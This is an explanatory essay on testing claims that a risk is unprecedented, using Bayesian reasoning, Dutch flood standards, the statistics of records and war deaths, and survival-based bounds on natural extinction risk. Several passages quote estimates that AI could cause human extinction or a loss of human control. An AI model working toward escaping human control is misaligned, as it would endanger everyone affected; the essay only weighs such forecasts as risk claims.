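# How to justify the claim that a present risk is unprecedented in human history

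## What it means to call a present risk unprecedented

A risk is unprecedented if it is greater than, or different in kind from, any that humanity faced in a stated period of the past. People have called the risks from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI) unprecedented. These claims are hard to check, partly because people rarely mean quite the same thing by the word.

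In a passage that others still quote, from the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), the British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that humanity will survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" if people act wisely over the next few centuries. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) traces the idea from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to a 2015 talk. Parfit suggested in the talk that the present may be the critical period in the history of the whole universe, since humans may be the only rational beings in it and could still "blow it". According to MacAskill, Parfit asserts the claim in his books without arguing for it. In the talk he gives one argument, which is that a single disaster on Earth could end human history, and that the danger will fall once people have settled other planets.

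Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, made a similar claim about a single technology. In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), he called the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced".

Several more such claims appeared in 2026. In January, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in a long essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", that AI was about to "test who we are as a species" (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). On 26 August, Bill Gates wrote in *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026) that AI would be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented" or "the worst source of injustice". He added that even in the best case, the transition will be "one of the most turbulent times in human history"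 (quoted in Sahu, *Turbulent AI era needs urgent global plan for transition*). On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X: "No other human activity poses this level of danger." AfroTech (2026) quotes his posts at length, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* put the number of views at over 110 million.

These statements have less in common than their tone suggests. Coxon compares AI only with other human activities, which excludes asteroids, and he writes in the present tense, which strictly excludes the past. Gates describes turbulence rather than danger, and his phrase "one of the most" allows that some earlier times may have been more turbulent. Bostrom ranks challenges by importance, which can depend on the possible benefits as well as the danger. Amodei makes no comparison in the words that Kahn quotes. Only Parfit ranks periods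 by how dangerous they are, and on the natural reading he includes future centuries.

### Four claims that the word runs together

A risk is unprecedented if it is new in kind, meaning that nothing in the past period chosen for comparison worked in the same way, or if it is greater than any risk of that period. Calling a risk unprecedented does not imply that it is large in absolute terms, or that the present matters more than any other time, past or future, though listeners often infer both.

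Evan Hubinger leads the team at Anthropic that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. In his reply to Coxon, which AfroTech quotes, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This is a claim about the size of the risk, with no comparison to the past, so it could be right even if some earlier decade had been worse.

Four imaginary islands show that each claim can be true while the other three are false. Each island has one settlement. The danger is the chance that something wipes out the settlement within a century, and the islanders count a danger of at least 1 in 20 as large. Once in each island's history, a ship will visit that can carry some of the islanders to the mainland, and they can do the most for their descendants in the century when it visits.

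| Island | Danger at issue | Worst danger in any past century | Danger this century | When the ship calls | The one claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A new lamp fuel | 1 in 1,000, from the volcano | 1 in 10,000 | Later | The danger is new in kind |
| B | The volcano | 1 in 1,000, from the volcano | 1 in 500 | Later | The danger is greater than any before |
| C | The volcano | 1 in 5, from the volcano | 1 in 10 | Later | The danger is large |
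| D | The volcano | 1 in 1,000, from the volcano | 1 in 1,000 | This century | The present matters most |

The people of island A can truthfully call the lamp fuel an unprecedented danger, although it is only a tenth as likely to destroy them as the volcano was in its worst century. The people of island C have every reason to be alarmed, but they cannot truthfully call their danger unprecedented.

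In *Guest essay*, an abridged version of his August text, Gates recalls that unemployment in the United States reached roughly 25% in 1933 and grants that AI may not push it that high. But he argues that those jobs came back when demand and investment returned, whereas he expects the losses from AI to outlast any economic cycle. If he is right, the danger is new in kind but may not be the greatest of its type.

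The claim about importance needs the most care, because high risk now does not establish it. MacAskill gives several reasons. The risk of extinction might be even higher in some later century, which could then matter more. The risk might stay high permanently, in which case humanity could expect only a short future and averting any one disaster would lose much of its value. Or the risk might be high but impossible for anyone to reduce. He therefore defines the influence of a time as the expected good (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) that a person achieves by spending a unit of resources directly at that time. Influence also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, would have lived at a pivotal time without being influential in this sense.

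A period can also be important without a disaster. MacAskill describes two views that lead people to think the present is special. The first, which uses the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase "time of perils", is that technology has given humanity the means to destroy itself, and that the risk will fall once humanity becomes wise enough to manage it or spreads to other planets. The second is value lock-in, the idea that some coming technology will let whoever controls it fix their values for the rest of history. If people built a superintelligent machine and kept it under control, their preferences could determine how humanity's descendants use everything within reach, even if nobody died. MacAskill himself thinks it quite unlikely that the present is the most influential time of all.

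### Terms for reasoning about risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Many unprecedented risks would fall well short of that. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, picks out three dangers from Gates's essay: stunted child development, emboldened criminals and disappearing jobs for young people.

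Even people who have existential risk in mind can mean different outcomes. AI researchers use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some of them mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two people who both answer "10%" may therefore be estimating the probability of different events.

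Natural risk comes from processes that our ancestors also faced, such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. Anthropogenic risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, comes from human activity. Some dangers are mixed, since a virus may jump from a wild animal without human help and then spread through air travel. The distinction matters because humanity has a very long record of living with natural risks and a short one of living with those it has made. Yann LeCun, the founder of the company AMI Labs, regards any p(doom), or estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, as a wild guess, yet Axios quotes him as saying that such a catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Coxon ranks the two the other way round. They disagree only about the relative likelihood of two present anthropogenic risks, and neither ranking would show how today compares with the past.

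The remaining terms are used in reasoning from past cases. Suppose a commuter wants to know whether the 8.10 train will leave late. She looks up its last 200 weekday departures and finds that 20 were late. Those 200 departures are her *reference class*, the set of past cases with which she compares the present one. The *base rate* is how often the outcome occurred in that class, here 10%. She uses it as her *prior*, the probability she gives to a late departure before she has any information about that day.

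At the station, five minutes before time, the board shows no platform. Her records cover this as well. The board was blank at that point on 12 of the 20 late mornings, or 60%, and on 18 of the 180 punctual ones, or 10%. A blank board is therefore six times as probable if the train will be late as it is if the train will be on time. That ratio, 6, is the *Bayes factor*. To use it she turns her prior of 10% into odds, 1 to 9, and multiplies:

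prior odds × Bayes factor = posterior odds

1/9 × 6 = 6/9

Odds of 6 to 9 are a probability of 6 in 15, or 40%. This is her *posterior*, the probability after taking the evidence into account. A direct count gives the same answer, since the train was late on 12 of the 30 mornings when the board was blank.

The resulting probability depends as much on the prior as on the evidence. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the same Bayes factor of 6 would raise the probability only to about 6 in 10,000, and she would need a factor of about 10,000 to reach 50%.

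Choosing a reference class is harder than the arithmetic, because the formula doesn't determine which one to use. If it has snowed, and the 8.10 train left late on half of all snowy mornings, 50% is a better prior than the 10% for all 200 mornings. If the railway introduced a new timetable on Monday, the record of those 200 mornings may be of little use. People who call a danger unprecedented often mean that past cases no longer apply, as with the new timetable.

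### What people use the claim to do

Gates writes that "analogies to the effects of past innovations are misleading". He argues that the shift of American workers from farms to offices, the comparison optimists prefer, took several generations and created new jobs that required human thought, while AI can replace the thought itself. Sahu reports that Gates expects the disruption within roughly a decade. The speed is a difference of degree, and earlier transitions could still help to measure it, but the replacement of thought is a difference in kind if he is right. Both points concern jobs, and neither helps to estimate the chance of extinction.

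People also use the claim to justify exceptional measures. "This unprecedented technology demands an unprecedented global response," Gates writes. He proposes new national and international institutions, taxes on robots and on the use of AI, and a class of work that only humans may do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports his view that dealing with the danger should be "the world's top priority". Coxon went further on limiting the technology itself. He said that slowing the race might require formal agreements on pace between rival companies, or a temporary industry-wide ban on some advances in capability, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

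These two uses conflict. Exceptional measures are justified only if the danger is large and the measures would reduce it. Novelty alone does not establish this, as the lamp fuel on island A shows. But the more of the past a speaker sets aside, the fewer cases remain for estimating the size of the danger. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, but Axios reports that he has also said anybody who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

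Axios observes that inside an AI lab a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of disaster. A safety engineer could estimate the plane's risk from the record of many earlier flights, but Hubinger's 10% has no comparable record behind it. That makes it a weaker estimate, though not necessarily too high, because the fact that a new kind of disaster has never happened is poor evidence that it is unlikely.

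Someone making or judging the claim can deal with these problems in order. The first step is to state the outcome, the past period and the measure of danger, because the claim can't be tested without them. The second is to estimate the risk that humanity faced in that period, much of which has to be inferred from humanity's survival. The last is to ask what has changed, and whether the change is fundamental enough that past frequencies no longer indicate the present risk.

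Even a case that passes the earlier tests is open to a general doubt. The present is one of a great many periods, so it is unlikely to be the special one. Earlier generations also issued grave warnings, and the record of those warnings affects how much to trust a new one. Anyone judging the claim can then apply these tests to the evidence about AI.

The decision about what to do should come after the tests of whether a risk is unprecedented. A risk that passes every test may still not justify a particular proposed measure. The volcano on island C fails them all, yet it may justify most of what the islanders can spend.

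## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

Suppose a speaker calls some danger "a one-in-ten-thousand-year challenge". The phrase could express at least three different claims, although its number makes it sound exact. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others.

An engineer would probably hear a return period, the average time between events of a given size if the yearly probability stays constant. A return period of 10,000 years corresponds to a yearly probability of 0.0001. The chance of at least one event in n years is then

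1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

which comes to about 1% for a century and 63% for 10,000 years. The last figure is not 100% because the events arrive at random. A stretch of 10,000 years has a 37% chance of containing none, a 37% chance of containing exactly one and a 26% chance of containing two or more.

A historian might instead read the claim as a rank, meaning the greatest challenge of the last 100 centuries. But the largest event in 10,000 years may not be of a size that returns every 10,000 years on average. Even if the yearly probabilities never change, there is a 14% chance that it is of a size that returns more often than every 5,000 years, and a 10% chance that it returns less often than every 100,000. It is also hard to estimate a return period from the historical record. If a kind of challenge has occurred exactly once in 10,000 years, a standard 95% confidence interval for its return period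 runs from about 1,800 to 395,000 years.

Calling something a once-in-10,000-years challenge describes how often it arises without giving the chance that people will fail it. If people fail such a challenge one time in ten, the disaster has a return period of 100,000 years. Once the challenge has arrived, however, the people facing it have a 10% chance of disaster, no matter how rare such challenges are. A casual listener may hear a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster and be reassured, while the speaker may believe the danger is high.

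### How engineers arrive at such figures

On 1 February 1953 a storm surge broke Dutch dikes in 67 places and killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. *The development of the Dutch Flood safety strategy* (Voorendt, 2015) reports that the water at Hoek van Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam, reached 3.85 metres above the national reference level. The highest earlier reading there, from 1894, was 3.28 metres. The government appointed a Delta Committee to advise on preventing another such flood.

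The committee first worked out how much worse the surge could have been. A higher tide, a worse storm track, a closer match between the peaks of wind and tide, and resonance in the sea basin could together have added 1.15 metres, bringing the level to 5.00 metres. The mathematician David van Dantzig and his colleagues then estimated how often the sea would rise that far. They took the water levels recorded between 1888 and 1956, kept the dangerous storms of November to January, and counted each storm once. They fitted an exponential distribution to these levels, in which each equal rise in the water cuts the yearly frequency by the same factor. Extended far beyond the highest observation, the distribution gave a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year at 5.13 metres. After discussions with the government's engineers, the committee settled on 5.00 metres.

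So the statement about 10,000 years rests on about 70 years of readings. The committee warned people to use the graph only with "great caution". The graph's line bends at around 3 metres, and van Dantzig suggested that the highest surges may come from a different type of storm. If they do, ordinary storms are a poor guide to the worst ones. In 2014 Henk Jan Verhagen of Delft University of Technology repeated the exercise with 150 years of data, corrected for sea level rise, and got 4.84 metres. This is close to the original result, but 150 years is still a short record for the purpose. KNMI, the Dutch meteorological institute, has turned to weather models, whose seasonal forecasts add up to more than 10,000 simulated years. It expects them to cut the statistical uncertainty by a factor of ten, though the result depends on how well the models reproduce extreme storms.

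The committee also had to choose the figure of 1 in 10,000, because it could not be found by measurement. Van Dantzig had balanced the cost of higher dikes against the losses from a flood and arrived at 1 in 125,000, with a water level of 6.00 metres. The committee preferred the less demanding standard, partly because water above the design level would not destroy everything at once.

That standard no longer governs Dutch dikes. Shortly before the law changed, Dutch Water Sector described the old system as limits on how often the water might exceed a given level, from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 10,000 per year. The new law, which took effect in January 2017, limits the probability that a levee fails, with values from 1 in 300 to 1 in 1,000,000 for more than 200 sections. ENW's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2016) explains that the standards now reflect the consequences of a flood as well as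 its probability. Under the Delta Programme's *Delta decision*, nobody behind the dikes should face a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood by 2050 at the latest.

Nuclear engineers use the same number, but per reactor-year. Proske traces their target of at most one case of core damage (severe damage to the fuel) per 10,000 reactor-years to the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1982 and the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1988. It is still a common guideline for operating plants. In the United States, the target ranks below the main safety goals, which the NRC intends for general use in writing regulations rather than for decisions on particular licences. According to a later NRC paper, the commissioners declined in June 2000 to make preventing severe core damage a safety goal in its own right.

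One reactor-year is one reactor running for one year, so the expected frequency of core damage worldwide depends on how many reactors are running. The IAEA's *In Operation & Suspended Operation* listed 415 reactors in operation in January 2026 and 23 in suspended operation. If every operating reactor just met the target, core damage would occur somewhere in the world about once every 24 years, or once every 23 years if all 438 were running. The textbook *Nuclear Safety* describes an earlier version of this calculation, in which one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years and roughly 500 reactors gave one melt every 40 years. Both calculations use a target in place of a measured rate.

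"Once in 10,000 years" means little unless the speaker says what it applies to, which might be one stretch of coast, one technology or all of humanity. If humanity faced 50 separate kinds of danger, each with a return period of 10,000 years, one would occur every 200 years on average.

### Dangers that people pass through once

A yearly rate makes sense for storms, which return every winter, and for reactors, which run year after year, but not for some other dangers. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains why, using a distinction it credits to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A state risk accrues for as long as a condition lasts. For example, an asteroid is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029 because the Earth is exposed for another year. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from passing into a new state, and its size generally does not depend on how long the passage takes. The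 entry gives the development of AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk.

A one-off passage has no return period, because there is no series of events with gaps to average. Assigning it one can greatly overstate the long-run risk. Suppose that a passage lasts ten years and has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Spread evenly, that is about 1.05% a year, or a return period of 95 years. Applying this rate for a century gives a 65% probability of catastrophe, but if the danger ends with the passage, the probability is still 10%.

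A forum post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, makes a related criticism of the Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which put the chance of human extinction at 0.1% a year. At that constant rate, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The post accepts the 100-year figure as plausible but considers the 10,000-year figure much too low, because part of the danger may be a transition that people either survive or don't, and because the rate itself is uncertain. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, for example, thinks 0.1% is at least ten times too high.

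Uncertainty about the annual risk has a large effect on the estimated chance of survival. Someone who finds annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at about 18%, the average of the chances at each rate (almost zero and 37%). Applying the average rate, 0.055%, to every year would give only 0.4%.

Some suspected dangers may not exist at all. The post quotes Talbot Page's remark that for these "there is only one 'trial'", since the catastrophic hypothesis is either true or false. The probability then expresses how unsure people are about a fixed fact, and it does not become a frequency however many uneventful years pass.

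Many dangers combine the two types. Nuclear weapons arrived in a single transition and have posed a state risk ever since, and the post acknowledges that some danger from AI might persist after the transition. A speaker should therefore say which part the number covers. For a transition, "one in ten thousand years" can at most mean that transitions this dangerous have happened about that often. Nobody can estimate that rate with any confidence from one earlier example, or none.

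### How much it means to hold the record

The claim about rank is easier to test, because there is a mathematical theory of records. If someone scored each of the last 100 centuries for danger, and every ordering of the scores were equally probable (that is, the centuries were exchangeable), each century would be equally likely to have the highest score. The probability that the latest century had it would therefore be 1%. *Extremes and Records* (2019) derives the general rule that, for independent draws from a single distribution, the nth value exceeds all earlier ones with probability 1/n. *Records in the classical and quantum standard map* (2015) points out that the shape of the distribution makes no difference, so the rule is the same whether the world is calm or violent.

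Yet records are not rare over the whole stretch. Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of them:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.19

The first century sets a record for danger by default. On average, about four later centuries also set one, and people living in them could truthfully have said that theirs was the most dangerous so far, although the underlying process had not changed. Most of these records come early, with an average of 2.9 in the first ten centuries and only 0.7 in the last fifty.

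Knowing that a risk sets a record also tells us little about the future. *Records in a changing world* notes that we can use the date of one record to predict the date of the previous record, but not the next. The average wait for the next record is infinite, even though a record set in the 100th century has an even chance of being broken by the 200th.

A record can still be good evidence that something has changed. Without a change, the present century would have a 1% chance of being the most dangerous of all. If a change has made it the most dangerous, that probability is 100%, so the Bayes factor is at most 100. This is substantial evidence, but it would not overcome a very low prior, and how low the prior should be depends on how one treats the present relative to other times.

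The factor shrinks quickly if the speaker picks the measure after looking at the data. With 50 independent measures of danger, the chance that the latest century holds the record on at least one of them is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

and the Bayes factor falls from 100 to about 2.5. Real measures overlap, which lowers the 39% somewhat. Statisticians who test many hypotheses usually demand a smaller probability from each, but that remedy is not available here, because no record among 100 centuries can be rarer than 1 in 100. The speaker has to choose the measure first.

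A few wars from the data in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) show how much depends on that choice. The deaths are the middle estimates, and each share is the deaths divided by the world population at the time, from the same data.

| Conflict | Deaths | Share of people alive | Share per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms, China, 220–280 | 38 million | 19% | 0.3% |
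| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 13 million | 5% | 0.7% |
| First World War, 1914–1918 | 15 million | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 73 million | 3% | 0.5% |

Among these four, the Second World War is the worst by number of deaths, the Three Kingdoms by share of humanity killed, and the An Lushan rebellion by share killed per year. Even this ranking is uncertain, since Cirillo and Taleb warn that the true toll of the An Lushan rebellion could be ten times smaller.

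Exchangeability can also fail. Population, weapons and trade carry over from one century to the next, so dangerous centuries tend to follow one another. *Records in Fractal Stochastic Processes* (2017) examines the simplest case, a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step up or down. Records then cluster, and in a long series each record has a 50% chance of being immediately followed by another. In a walk of 100 centuries, the latest has about a 6% chance of being the record, rather than 1%, which reduces the Bayes factor to less than 20.

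### When one event outweighs the rest

The Second World War killed almost five times as many people as the First, but a jump that large can happen by chance because war deaths have a heavy tail. This means that extreme values, though rare, are common enough to dominate the total. For many other quantities, such a jump would be a clear sign that something had changed, as it would be if someone were five times as tall as the previous tallest person on record.

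Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates heavy-tailed distributions by imagining that Americans kept their average height but that their heights followed a power law, a common distribution of this kind. About 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 as tall as a giraffe, and one as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in a line would pass long runs of tiny people and then meet a giant whose height alone shifted the average.

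In a power law, the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^−α. Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, the largest of which, the Second World War, caused 16.6 million battle deaths. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths he estimates α at 1.53. It follows that if a war breaks the record, the probability that it does so by a factor of at least k is

k^−(α − 1) = k^−0.53

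The new record has a 69% chance of being at least double the old one and a 30% chance of being at least ten times the old one. So even a war ten times as deadly as any before it would, on its own, be weak evidence that the causes of war had changed.

Long lulls in war are just as hard to interpret. The literature survey *Forecasting* (2020) quotes the historian Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was steadily declining and that Europe's recent peace of nearly forty years was "unparalleled". The First World War began 56 years later. Scholars have made a similar case about the decades since 1945, which they call the long peace.

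In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) tested whether that peace reflects a real change. He simulated many histories in which the rules stayed the same, keeping the start dates of the 95 wars but giving each war a size drawn at random from the actual sizes. He classed the top quarter, wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, and five between 1940 and 2003. A period as long and quiet as the later one appeared in 62% of the simulated histories, and a period as violent as the earlier one in 11%.

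He then extended the simulations into the future. According to *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. By that point, 95% of the simulated histories would contain more large wars than the real one. Even if no large war had followed 2003, the pattern would reach significance only a few decades sooner. If nothing has changed, the model gives a 43% chance per century of another war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

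The test could have missed a real halving in the rate of large wars. One began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003, but this drop could not be distinguished from chance. Clauset himself rules out only a dramatic change. He adds in Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* that a richer model, with information on who fought, where and why, might shorten the 100 to 140 years somewhat.

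Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar conclusion from a longer record. Their data cover 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 deaths each, including some mass killings by dictatorships. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. If such conflicts began at a constant rate, about half of all sixty-year periods would have none. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the data provide no evidence for or against a structural change, and they find no trend in the number of large conflicts since 1500.

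They also show that past averages understate the danger. The tail of their data is so heavy that a standard fit implies an infinite average number of deaths, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than are alive. When they cap deaths at the world's population, the model's average for major conflicts is about twice the average in the record, because the worst wars the model allows have not happened yet.

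Other researchers do find a break. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites several studies that place a possible change around 1950, one of which also suggests 1965. It mentions the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as other candidates. The number of candidates is a reason for caution, because searching through many dates can produce a false break, just as searching through many measures can produce a false record. But the studies use different data and methods, and Clauset's test is not sensitive enough to refute them.

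The statistics of war thus don't show whether the danger has fallen or risen since 1945. The better argument for a change is about causes. Cirillo and Taleb observe that a war in ancient Italy could not have harmed anyone in Australia, whereas people now have the technology to kill everyone on Earth. Counting past wars could not establish or refute this argument.

### A template for the claim

The speaker has to settle six things before a claim of this kind can be checked. The table fills them in for one version of the ten-thousand-year claim, applied to war. The 5% is only an illustration.

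| Element | What to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Which outcome, and how large | War kills at least 10% of the people alive within ten years |
| Period | Which stretch of time, compared with which past | 2026 to 2125, against each of the 100 centuries before |
| Population | Who is at risk | All of humanity |
| Comparison | New in kind, or greater than what | A higher chance than in any of those centuries |
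| Probability | How likely, and whether the risk accrues yearly or comes once | At least 5% over the century, as a state risk |
| Refutation | Which findings would sink the claim | An earlier century with an equal or higher chance, or good evidence that the present chance is below 5% |

For a transition, the speaker would replace the century with the passage itself and give one probability for the whole of it.

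Filling in the table reveals problems that are easy to miss in the slogan. By the highest estimate, the An Lushan rebellion killed 15% of the world's population in eight years, so the outcome in the example may have a precedent. That would not refute the claim, which is about how likely such a war is, not whether one has happened before. A very unlikely disaster can still happen, and a century at high risk can pass without one. But humanity's long survival does put an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction.

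The choice of period involves a trade-off. Cirillo and Taleb have data for only twenty centuries, and they use only the last five to analyze trends because so many earlier conflicts are missing. A claim about the last 10,000 years covers some eighty centuries for which Cirillo and Taleb's data contain no war deaths. Comparing the present with only the previous four centuries would give the claim better support from the data, but the latest of five exchangeable centuries has a 20% probability of holding the record, so the Bayes factor could be at most 5.

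Refutation is the hardest element to fill in, because waiting for the outcome provides very little evidence. A century without such a war has a probability of 95% if the chance of one is 5% per century, and 99% if the chance is 1%, so it would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.04. The speaker therefore needs to name evidence that could arrive sooner. For example, if a careful study showed that even an all-out nuclear war would kill fewer than 10% of the people alive, anyone who had based the 5% estimate on nuclear weapons would have to withdraw it.

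## Estimating past risk from the record of survival

Anyone who claims that the risk of human extinction is higher than it used to be needs an estimate of the past risk. Past frequencies can't provide one, because humanity has never died out, and adding up the known hazards would leave out any that nobody has discovered. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids both problems by using how long humanity has survived. This method gives only an upper limit on past natural risk, but that is enough, because the claim only requires that the past was less dangerous than the present.

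### The survival bound

Suppose that natural causes have given humanity the same small chance of extinction, m, in every year. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − m, and the chance of surviving t years is 1 − m multiplied by itself t times. When m is small, this is almost exactly

e^(−mt)

where e is about 2.718. Anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues round to 200,000. At a yearly rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting that long would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. (They give 1 in 200 million, apparently an arithmetical slip.) It is very hard to believe in a rate that high when people are still here.

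To turn this into a bound, they compare each rate with a negligible one of 1 in 100 million a year, under which humanity would almost certainly have survived. The relative likelihood of a rate is the chance of survival under that rate divided by the chance under the negligible one. If someone rejects every rate whose relative likelihood is below r, the highest rate that remains is

m = ln(1/r) / t

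If r is one in a million, ln(1/r) is 13.8, and dividing by 200,000 years gives a bound of 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. If r is one in ten, ln(1/r) is 2.3 and the bound is 1 in 87,000 a year.

A relative likelihood of one in ten means that survival is ten times as probable under the negligible rate as under a rate of 1 in 87,000, which is a Bayes factor of ten. It does not mean that the rate has a 10% probability of being that high. A strong prior could outweigh a factor of ten, but few people hold a prior strong enough to outweigh the factor of a million against a rate of 1 in 14,000. This is why Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat the bound of 1 in 14,000 as nearly certain and express only modest confidence in 1 in 87,000.

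The bound tightens if the record starts earlier.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly bound, relative likelihood 1 in 10 | Yearly bound, relative likelihood 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
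| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The two million years of survival in the last row limit only the extinction rate of the whole genus *Homo*. A single species could have faced a higher rate, because a genus survives as long as any of its species does. *Homo* is still here, although *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals are extinct. The bounds from 200,000 years don't have this weakness.

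Over a century, a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 adds up to about 1 in 140, and a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 870. If the yearly risk varied, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that the same bound applies to its average over the whole period. This is a serious limitation for anyone who claims that the present is riskier than every past century. If humanity had passed through one century with a 50% chance of extinction and had otherwise been safe, it would still have had an even chance of surviving, so its survival is hardly any evidence against such a century. Twenty such centuries would have cut the chance to about one in a million. We can therefore conclude from the record that very dangerous centuries were rare among the 2,000 or so that *Homo sapiens* has lived through, but not that there were none.

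Looking only at the last 10,000 years does not help either, because that record alone gives an upper bound of about 1 in 4,300 a year, or 2.3% a century, at a relative likelihood of one in ten. Someone making a claim about those years does better to use the longer record and argue that natural hazards were about as dangerous before then.

Whichever record the speaker uses, the bound applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined, so it does not limit the risk from a hazard that people have recently created. If modern life has made a natural danger worse, the bound limits only the natural part of the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of a natural disease that spreads further because of modern travel. For its chance of causing extinction to exceed 1 in 1,000 a year, modern conditions would need to multiply the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870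 on the tightest bound, which would make most of the risk human-made.

### Checks against fossils and known hazards

If humanity had survived a high natural risk by luck, other species should show signs of that risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite fossil-record estimates for mammals as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per year. Other estimates are lower, including 0.4 for mammals of the last 66 million years and 0.023 from genetic family trees, though critics dispute the genetic method. All of these rates are well below the bounds based on 200,000 years of human survival. The highest rate is above the genus bound of 1 in 870,000, which is another reason not to treat that bound as a firm limit for one species.

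The survival times of humanity's closest relatives suggest a similar extinction risk. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median span of a hominin species in the fossil record is 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the record. If the extinction rate was constant, the corrected median implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 million. Our ancestors probably helped to wipe out some of these species, so the natural rate may have been lower.

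Mass extinctions are far rarer than the bound allows. Counting the smaller ones as well as the famous five, there have been 18 in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

A different check is whether any known hazard occurs more often than the bound allows. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review published by Cambridge University Press, collects newer estimates for several of the hazards in the 2019 study.

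| Hazard | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | *Extinction of the human species* |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | Every 500,000 years | 1 in 120,000 for the coming century |
| Very large volcanic eruption | Every 17,000 or every 1.1 million years, depending on the study | Every 60,000 to 6 million years, for one the size of Toba |
| Flood basalt, a vast and long-lasting flow of lava | Every 32 million years | Every 20 to 30 million years |
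| Nearby exploding star or gamma-ray burst | Every 100 million years (exploding star) or 170 million (burst) | Every 250 to 500 million years |

Knowledge can lower a risk estimate while the hazard stays the same, as the two figures for asteroids show. One impact every 500,000 years would mean a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have since traced the paths of about 95% of asteroids this size, and the estimate for the coming century is now 24 times lower.

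Only the large eruptions come near the bound of 1 in 14,000 a year. Their frequency of one every 17,000 years is slightly below it and exceeds only the less certain bound of 1 in 87,000, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that it exceeds the first. Most such eruptions probably don't threaten extinction. The largest of the last two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago, and some researchers think it nearly wiped out humanity. But archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, some climate records show no severe volcanic winter in Africa, and most other great apes show no collapse in numbers at that time. This evidence does not exclude a short, severe disaster followed by a quick recovery. According to *Extinction of the human species*, volcanologists still doubt that any single eruption could kill everyone.

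All these checks concern extinction. Baum (2022), in *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks*, argues that researchers have relied too heavily on the record of survival and that natural risk may be significantly larger than they found. Early humans had no power grids or world trade to lose, so their survival is weak evidence of how a modern civilisation would fare under the same eruption or epidemic. Baum identifies natural pandemics, near-Earth objects and space weather as potentially large risks, but stresses that their size needs more research.

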